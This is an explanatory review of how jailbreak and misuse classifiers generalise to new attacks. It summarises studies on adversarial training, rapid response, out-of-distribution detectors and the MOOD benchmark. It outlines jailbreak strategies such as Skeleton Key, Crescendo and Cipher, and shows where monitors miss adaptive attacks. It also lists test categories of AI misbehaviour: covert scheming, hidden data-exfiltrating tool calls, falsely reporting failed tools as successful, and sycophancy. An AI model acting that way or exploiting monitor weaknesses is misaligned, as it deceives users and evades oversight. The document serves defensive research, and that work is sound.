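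## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

A developer who adds a known attack to the training set may expect the classifier to catch the same attack again, variants of it, or attacks with no obvious similarity to it. Meeting each expectation requires different training data.

A classifier can learn to catch a repeated attack from one correctly labelled copy, provided the attack reappears in the same surroundings. PIGuard caught only about half of the attacks it had trained on when they were placed inside tool outputs. To catch variants of an attack, a classifier needs training examples that vary whatever an attacker is likely to change, such as the wording or the forbidden request, as well as harmless text in the same form. Unrelated attacks share only their purpose. Training pushes a classifier to detect that purpose only if the training attacks differ in nearly everything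 else and the harmless examples have the same surface features as the attacks.

A shortcut can look like protection against variants. The 24 attacks that Akhi added to training, 15 of them encoded and nine split across variables, led the classifier to flag most harmless encoded text. The side effect on split text was smaller. The test had 50 prompts of each kind, with encodings and ways of splitting that appeared nowhere in the dataset:

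| Classifier | Encoded attacks caught | Harmless encoded text flagged | Split attacks caught | Harmless split text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the 24 examples | 23.3% | 8.0% | 96.0% | 23.3% |
| With the 24 examples | 96.0% | 90.7% | 100% | 64.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 98.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

ProtectAI v2 also flagged nearly all encoded text, harmful or not, but it raised far fewer false alarms on split text.

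### People who search for mistakes

One way to get varied attacks is to ask people to fool the classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on the successful messages, then asked workers to fool both the new version and the original. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages.

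| Round | Average score out of 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Collected messages with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% | 1.2% |

As a control, the team collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to fool. Of these, 18.2% contained profanity. The next table gives the F1 for offensive messages of the original classifier and of two retrained versions:

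| Test messages | Original | Retrained on control messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.833 | 0.821 | 0.780 |
| Control messages | 0.681 | 0.880 | 0.837 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 0.686 | 0.782 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.621 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.599 |

The zeros are by design, because every adversarial message had to fool the original classifier. The F1 of the classifier trained on control messages (middle column) fell from 0.686 to 0.137 over the three rounds, even though nobody was trying to fool it. This drop is more informative because it shows that the later messages were harder in general.

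Adversarial training lowered F1 on Wikipedia comments by about five points, compared with one point for the control data. F1 doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, but false alarms seem likely, because the harmless messages added to the training data were friendly small talk and probably included few that resembled subtle insults.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that continued a story by one sentence. A DeBERTa classifier was meant to reject sentences that introduced an injury to a character, and to almost never miss one. The team at Redwood Research, a safety research group, attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks to make 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 with a tool that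 highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team removed an ordinary example for each one it added, so the training set stayed the same size.

Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a mistake in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. Each later classifier also caught more of the attacks aimed at its predecessors. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

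Adversarial training made the classifier more robust without visibly worsening its performance on ordinary data. Of 2,447 injurious sentences in a fresh sample, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Their false-positive rates were 25.5% and 24.5%, respectively. Rates this high were acceptable only because the system could discard a sentence and generate another. A chatbot can't discard a quarter of its users' requests, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training preserves performance at the thresholds most products need.

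In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler, posting as dmz, later judged the results weaker than the team had hoped. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a flagrantly violent example that the final classifier let through. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The team had updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could keep repeating simple tactics. Retraining after every small batch might have forced them to find others.

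### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Collecting thousands of attacks by hand takes too long if a new jailbreak is already spreading. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could start from a single example. They chose six jailbreak strategies and prepared a variant of each that the defence would not see until the test:

| Strategy | What it does | Variant kept for testing |
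|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites a request until it works | Adds misspellings, translated words and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Also dictates how the reply should begin |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of compliance before the request | Uses more examples |
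| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually to a forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

The defence uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to generate variants of each observed jailbreak. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new jailbreak that uses the same strategy to request something else. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which checked the inputs to three language models, on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. They then reset the threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training set as before.

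With one observed example per strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. Peng and colleagues also tried four simpler defences, including one in which a language model wrote text patterns to match each jailbreak. That defence cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but was much less effective against variants, as one would expect of a method that relies on exact wording.

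Generating more examples from the observed attacks produced much of the benefit. The average success rate across familiar attacks and their variants was 12% when the guard model trained on the observed examples alone and about 1.3% with 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. The team repeated the observed examples to make the training sets equally large, so the improvement came from variety rather than the number of examples. Using the strongest generator instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as generators became more capable.

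Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard model may have partly adapted to that source. The WildChat prompts had passed a filter for inappropriate content, so few of them would have resembled a jailbreak. The test would therefore miss false alarms like those Akhi's classifier raised on harmless encoded text.

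The generated attacks can make such false alarms more likely. In one published example, the generator copied the Skeleton Key format but made a harmless request, asking how to build a community warning device from household materials. Training on this prompt with an attack label teaches the guard model to flag the format. Off-topic attacks from automated red teaming had a similar effect on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

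Peng and colleagues call the variants out-of-distribution, even though the guard model had trained on an example of each of the six strategies in the test. Their results are good evidence that a developer can quickly cover variants of a known strategy, but they don't measure protection against a new one.

### Noticing the new attack automatically

Rapid response depends on someone identifying a successful jailbreak. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this step. Llama Guard 3 had caught 72% of plain harmful requests in their tests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% after three kinds of disguise. Their own guard model, based on the small language model GPT-2, looks for prompts unlike its training data. It represents a prompt as a vector f and measures the distance to the average vector μ of the safe and of the unsafe training prompts:

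d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

The matrix Σ describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where they vary little. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates the guard model on it.

Yang and colleagues tested ten jailbreak methods. The guard model needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on further examples of the same method, while Llama Guard needed four. Both models learned more slowly from requests encoded in base64 or translated into Zulu.

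After the updates, the new guard model still had an F1 of about 0.85 on ordinary prompts. That sounds reassuring, but 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful. If F1 refers to the harmful class, as it usually does, a model that flagged everything would score

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 0.80

An F1 of 0.85 could mean a false-positive rate of 17% at 80% recall, or 44% at 90% recall. The version trained by updating all of the model's weights, rather than a small added set, caught every jailbreak and scored an F1 of 0.80 on ordinary prompts. A model that flags everything would get the same results.

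The updates also contained only attacks. In real use, some unfamiliar prompts would be harmless, like the JSON records in the earlier example, so the system would need a reliable way to label unfamiliar prompts before training on them.

### Attack families missing from training

To test whether a classifier catches attacks unrelated to those it has seen, researchers have to leave whole families of attacks out of its training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025), a BERT classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on random splits. When the team held out one type at a time, the classifier missed none of the jailbreaks in two types, 4% in each of two others and 8% in appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest. Accuracy was at least 99% in every test, so if the test sets kept the original ratio of about nine harmless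 prompts to one jailbreak, the false-positive rate was below 2%.

These losses are small, but the held-out types weren't very new. Three of the five involve claiming that the model has some special mode or privilege, and nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection. A classifier with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the type labels, so some prompts of the "unseen" type probably remained in training. The near-perfect recall in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* was also measured on closely related families.

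Results are much worse when the families differ more. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained linear probes on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, then tested them on twelve jailbreak families absent from training. These included role-play templates, Zulu translations, requests broken into parts, and a family called SAA, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. They set the threshold on real users' prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%:

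| Monitored model | Mean AUC | Mean recall | Actual false-positive rate | SAA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 36.3% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 41.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 28.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 18.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

Adding examples of the missing family can fix that family and harm others. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of its harmful reference prompts with SAA examples. In a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful requests. They then reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate:

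| Monitored model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA examples | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Mistral, the change made both figures worse. MTK uses its reference prompts in an unusual way, so the size of these trade-offs may not carry over to a fine-tuned classifier. A fine-tuned classifier could still have a similar trade-off if the new attack examples raised the scores of harmless prompts, forcing the developer to raise the threshold.

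### Why an opponent differs from a fixed shift

The experiments with held-out families use attacks that don't respond to the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses a share m_k of attacks of type k, and a share q_k of all attacks are of that type. Under a fixed shift, the q_k may differ from those in training but then stay put, so the overall miss rate is

Σ_k q_k · m_k

A developer can estimate the classifier's overall miss rate on new attacks from a labelled sample of them, and reduce it by covering the common types. Adaptive attackers try different attacks and keep using those that work, which pushes the overall miss rate towards the rate for the type the classifier misses most often. If there are ten equally common types and the classifier misses 1% of nine and 80% of the tenth, it misses 8.9% overall. Once attackers discover the tenth type and use only that, it misses 80%. The developer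 can add that type to the training set, but attackers will then look for an eleventh, and a test set of last month's attacks won't include it.

Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. By the third round, the crowdworkers averaged only 1.6 points out of five. When they instead wrote replies within a conversation, against a classifier trained on all three rounds, their average rose to 2.89. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless after one question and cruel after another, but the classifier received only the reply. Three rounds of training on single messages had not taught it to detect harm that depends on context.

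Peng and colleagues note that adaptive testing has defeated many published defences, some within hours of release. A classifier's measured recall therefore applies only to the attacks in the sample. Harmless users don't try to trigger false alarms, so the false-positive rate is subject only to ordinary distribution shift, and developers can measure it on a recent sample of traffic.

Some researchers make the search part of training. With θ for the defender's weights and a for the attacker's strategy, the aim is

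min_θ max_a loss(θ, a)

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a second language model as the attacker, on the grounds that a fixed dataset leaves the defender open to attacks it doesn't contain. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training the defender and the attacker, freezing one while the other learns, and uses an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate.

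In all three, the defender is the language model that answers the user, so their results don't directly measure how much a separate classifier would gain. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) applies the idea to guard models, using reinforcement learning to steer the generator of training queries. In practice, the maximum covers only attacks the trained attacker can find, so a person with a different idea may still get through.

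### Is it worth making attacks harder to find?

A defence that an expert can eventually beat may still stop many people and slow down the rest. If each attempt has an independent chance m of getting through, an attacker needs 1/m attempts on average. Multiplying the observed jailbreaks cut m from 12% to 1.3%, which raises the average from about 8 attempts to 77. Real attackers would need fewer because they learn from failures and can choose the strategy that works best. However, every failed attempt gives the operator another chance to notice the attacker.

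The most direct evidence comes from studies in which people attacked a classifier before and after it was trained on earlier attacks. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes. In Dinan and colleagues' study, workers' success rate fell by three-quarters over three rounds. Both groups could see the classifier's verdicts as they searched. But Ziegler's contractors mostly found borderline cases, and a determined attacker could easily spend 26 minutes. Automated attackers have since made searching much cheaper, as Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounties showed.

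A delay helps if it gives the developer time to find a new jailbreak and retrain to cover it before attackers have used it much. Peng and colleagues therefore expect rapid response to work best when misuse requires long use of a jailbroken model, or when attackers first try out a jailbreak on minor requests. If a single answer could cause serious harm, covering the attack afterwards would be too late.

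## Is more varied training data enough?

Rapid response covers a new attack only after somebody has found it. Developers would prefer a classifier trained on enough kinds of harm to recognise kinds absent from its training data. This ability is hard to test in a released guard model, because the model's training data may already include any failure the tester thinks of. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these models on seven kinds of failure that the dataset leaves out.

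### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. One language model wrote replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each reply was. The scores determined whether each conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open language models, to predict the label.

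They set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations from the training distribution. These are the results for the guard model based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 784 | 90.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 583 | 46.3% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 1,458 | 0.6% |
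| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for instance to send out user data | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.0% |
| Scheming | Plans in its written reasoning to do harm undetected | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 82.7% |

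The published average of 38.8% includes the familiar set. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average is 31.3%.

The prompts in the last three sets come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the replies are unfamiliar. The guard model did better on these sets than on most of the others. "Controlling" may also be more familiar than intended. Feng and colleagues had a language model check the training data for each kind of failure, and it matched 7.8% of the training conversations to the description of "controlling", more than to any other. They attribute most such matches to mistakes by the language model.

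The tool conversations show why some failures are hard to detect. In one, a function for creating a playlist returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. The reply would be harmless if the function had worked, so the guard model can detect the failure only by comparing the reply with the function's output. Little in its training data would have trained it to make that comparison.

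### Is it variety or similarity?

Feng and colleagues next added the other failure types to the training data. The seven sets were designed to differ from the original training set but not from each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union", they trained a separate guard model on each of the other six failure types, always together with the original training set. A conversation x from the held-out type i counts as caught if any of the six models flags it:

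S_j(x) > t_j for at least one j ≠ i

Here S_j is the score from the model trained on type j, and t_j is that model's threshold. The "all but one" method trains a single guard model on all six types at once. Both methods benefit when one of the six resembles the held-out type. If the single model catches clearly more than the union, learning from several types together must have helped.

| Held-out type | Original training | Union of six models | One model, all six types |
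|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. The gain on scheming appeared in all six base models, but the gain on hidden tool calls was clear only in the three Gemma models. On the other types, the single model did about as well as the union or somewhat worse. Training on more types could also hurt. A Qwen2.5 32B model trained on hidden tool calls caught 27.6% of the missing-tool conversations, while one trained on all six other types caught only 7.3%.

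The union has an advantage because it is allowed more false positives. Each of its six models may flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model is limited to 1%. A tie could therefore hide a real benefit from variety. But the single model also has an advantage, because it trained on 8,000 to 9,700 extra conversations, compared with 583 to 2,203 for each member of the union. A control with equal amounts of extra data would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

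The added conversations were also all harmful. A guard model could have caught more tool deception by treating any tool call as a sign of harm, much as Akhi's classifier came to flag harmless encoded text. The 1% limit might not reveal this, because it applies to safe conversations based on ordinary chat prompts. MOOD has no separate sets of harmless tool use or code.

### Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs

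Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone. They propose running a second detector alongside the guard model to measure how much a conversation differs from the training data. This detector needs no examples of the failure it is meant to catch, but it can't distinguish new kinds of harmful text from harmless ones.

Feng and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance in one of their detectors, as Yang and colleagues did to find unfamiliar jailbreaks. They take the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token of each safe training conversation and compute the mean and covariance. They then score a new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

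The other detector uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a model on the safe conversations, then average the perplexity over all the tokens in a new conversation.

Distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller, so the two can't simply be added. The combined score is

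S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x)

where S_OOD is the detector's score, or the average of both detectors' scores after rescaling. Feng and colleagues choose the largest weight λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. This rule uses no unfamiliar data.

With both detectors, the published average for Gemma 2 9B rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average over the seven unfamiliar types alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, and scheming, where it rose from 37.1% to 51.4%. Recall reached only 0.6% on insecure code, 0.7% on missing tools and 2.2% on hidden tool calls.

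The perplexity detector fails on tool deception partly because it averages over the whole conversation, which dilutes the few surprising words in a false claim about a tool. Simple probes fail on long prompts for the same reason. Sycophantic replies contain many more surprising words. In the guard model's activations, familiar conversations lie mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also fall near that line, so the Mahalanobis distance adds little to the guard score for them. Insecure code and tool deception lie further away, and the distance helped more there in relative terms, though its best result for Gemma 2 9B on these three types was 8.5%.

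The gain looks less secure because it depends on the version of the Mahalanobis detector. Feng and colleagues tried six, which used activations from the guard model or the original language model and combined tokens in different ways. The version described above raised the published average by 6.0 points, and the other five raised it by at most 1.8. The researchers judged the versions by their results on the same unfamiliar test sets, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

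The answer also depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, both detectors together raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%, but at 2% they raised it from 44.1% to 50.2%.

An ensemble, another common way to estimate uncertainty, didn't help. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest score, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The models' scores were so closely correlated that the ensemble did slightly worse than a single model.

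### The cost for harmless but unusual text

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall, seven unfamiliar types | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
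| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| With a prompted model's own uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |

If 1% of a product's harmless conversations were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis detector would raise the overall false-positive rate from 1% to nearly 2%. The prompted model in the last row, which rates its confidence that a conversation is acceptable, gives a smaller gain but adds hardly any false positives.

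Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the mean and covariance. The Swahili false-positive rate dropped from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on harmful conversations didn't change.

A one-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows why so few examples were enough. Suppose that 10,000 safe English conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie at about 100. In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so theirs is 100. After 20 Swahili conversations join the data, they make up a share p of about 0.002, and the variance becomes

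1 + p(1 − p)·100² ≈ 21

The standard deviation is now about 4.6, so the distance of a new Swahili conversation falls to about 22 standard deviations. This number would hardly change if Swahili conversations had started further away, because the added examples would also increase the variance. With N original conversations and m added ones, the distance can't exceed about √(N/m), which is 22.4 here. Adding 80 examples instead of 20 would halve this limit.

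The repair needs few examples because the detector only has to recognize Swahili, while a classifier would have to learn which Swahili conversations are harmful. Translation also changes every conversation in a similar way, so a few examples represent the rest. Harmless tool outputs would probably need more because they come in many formats. The Swahili repair leaves recall unchanged if the other failures differ from the training data in other directions.

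The same fix could make harmful Swahili look familiar, so that only the guard model could catch it. The guard model has a 0% false-positive rate on Swahili, but MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so this rate doesn't show whether the model understands the language or flags nothing written in it. The probes that Balani and Panda trained on English could barely separate harmful from harmless prompts in some languages.

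An operator can limit the damage from false alarms by sending unfamiliar conversations for review instead of blocking them. This could also help with the confident misses that Biswas found, because a cascade could send inputs far from the training data to the language model even when the classifier gave them a confident score.

### A larger model or better data?

Making the guard model larger is simpler than adding detectors, but in MOOD it helped slightly less. Replacing Qwen2.5 1.5B with Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 20 times as many parameters, raised the published average from 29.3% to 36.0%. Adding both detectors to the 1.5B model raised it to 36.7%.

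The table compares larger models, detectors and extra training data. Each figure is the average recall over the seven unfamiliar types. In the last column, the guard model trained on the six types other than the one being tested.

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors | Trained on six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
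| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

For all six base models, the extra training data raised recall more than the detectors did. The smallest Qwen model with extra data did better than the largest one without it. Feng and colleagues emphasize this comparison less because they wanted to isolate the effect of variety, and some of the gain comes from similarity between the types. A developer would benefit whether the gain came from variety or similarity. New failures in practice may resemble known ones, though perhaps less than these sets resemble each other. The detectors have the advantage of needing no harmful examples beyond those in the original training set.

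Larger models didn't always do better. Recall on scheming was 35.8% for the smallest Qwen guard model and 24.8% for the largest. Both models caught less than 1% of each kind of tool deception and none of the insecure code. Gemma 2 27B gained almost nothing from using the two detectors together. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every model size.

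### Learning only from safe text

A more radical approach is to train without harmful examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present T3, a detector that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags whatever differs too much from them. They argue that ordinary requests occupy a fairly compact region of a language model's representations, and that attacks have to fall outside it.

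T3 uses three text encoders, each of which turns a prompt into a vector. It compares a prompt with a reference set of safe prompts and with the other prompts in the batch being tested. Around each reference prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. Around the tested prompt, it draws another ball, whose size depends on its k nearest neighbours in the batch. It then computes four statistics:

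| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the tested prompt lies inside any reference ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain it |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside its own ball |
| Coverage | Whether its own ball contains any reference prompt |

"Precision" and "recall" don't have their usual meanings here. With three encoders, each prompt yields twelve numbers. T3 fits a statistical model to the numbers for safe prompts, then gives a high score to any prompt whose numbers are unlikely under that model.

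Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95, the main published measure, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures instead appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones. In one test, with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

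On that reading, the table shows how many harmful prompts T3 caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. The results are for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around the safe examples.

| Benchmark | Contents | T3 | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 98% | 48% (Perspective) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments | 83% | 86% (Perspective) |
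| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 83% | 33% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42% | 64% (Llama Guard 3) |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 55% | 33% (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts with safe look-alikes | 12% | 26% (Perspective) |

Perspective is a service that scores text for toxicity, and PolyGuard is a guard model. T3 does very well on some benchmarks for a detector trained without harmful text. But a false-positive rate of 5% is high for most products. At that rate, with one attack per thousand inputs, even a detector with 98% recall would have a precision of about 2%.

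The tests also make harm easier to detect than it would be in use. In most of them, the harmful prompts come from a benchmark and the safe ones from the same collections as T3's training data. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the source. On a set of policy violations involving code, T3's AUC was above 0.99, but the test included no harmless prompts from that set. For another benchmark, WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless. Most of these tests lack the unfamiliar harmless text that leave-one-dataset-out testing would include.

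OR-Bench tested T3 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, after T3 had trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts. T3's best version caught 78% of the harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, while Llama Guard 3 caught 85% without that training. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as safe examples and the rejected replies as harmful ones, every method performed at about chance. The two replies often differed by only a few words, and some of the "safe" ones contained long lists of profanities.

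T3 could also have trouble because two of its four statistics depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains hundreds of similar insults, each insult's nearest neighbours are other insults, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts. A lone insult among harmless requests would have a much larger ball, which might contain many safe reference prompts. On four benchmarks, using only the two statistics that don't depend on the batch raised the published miss rate from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A live service where attacks are rare might therefore have a miss rate closer to that of the two-statistic version, although Ganguly and colleagues don't test this.

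The Mahalanobis distance, which helped in MOOD, failed when applied to general-purpose text vectors. Its AUC on AdvBench was 0.27, so the harmful requests usually looked more typical than the safe ones. A short, plainly worded request for something dangerous can be ordinary language. MOOD's best version used activations from a guard model that had already learned from labelled examples of harm, which may explain the difference.

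### Varying the policy

Varied inputs and a detector for unusual text do not help when the policy changes but the inputs stay the same. Guard models can accept a new list of hazards in the prompt, but a model trained with only one list may have memorised the answers and ignore the new list. Developers can discourage this by varying the policy during training.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guard models, describes a clean way to do so. Its training data contain 1,908 pairs. Both halves of a pair have the same image and risk category, but one has a policy that blocks the image and the other has a policy that permits it. A model that ignores the policy has to give both halves the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. The data also include reworded policies, which make it harder to memorise which answer goes with a particular wording. None of the 28 policies used for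 evaluation appears in the training data.

The pairs work like the clean twins that Kale and Vishwanath used for injected tool outputs, except that the rule changes instead of the input.

For text, *DynaGuard* (2025) uses many more policies. Its dataset, DynaBench, contains 40,000 custom policies, each with some simulated chatbot conversations that follow the policy and others that break it. With so many policies, memorising the answers for each one is less practical than learning to apply the policy's text. A separate evaluation set includes human-written policies on subjects not in the training set.

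Guard models still can't apply arbitrary rules reliably. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guard models that accept custom policies. The models had the most trouble when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately improved the results, so some errors probably came from handling many rules at once. More training examples of each rule might not fix those errors.
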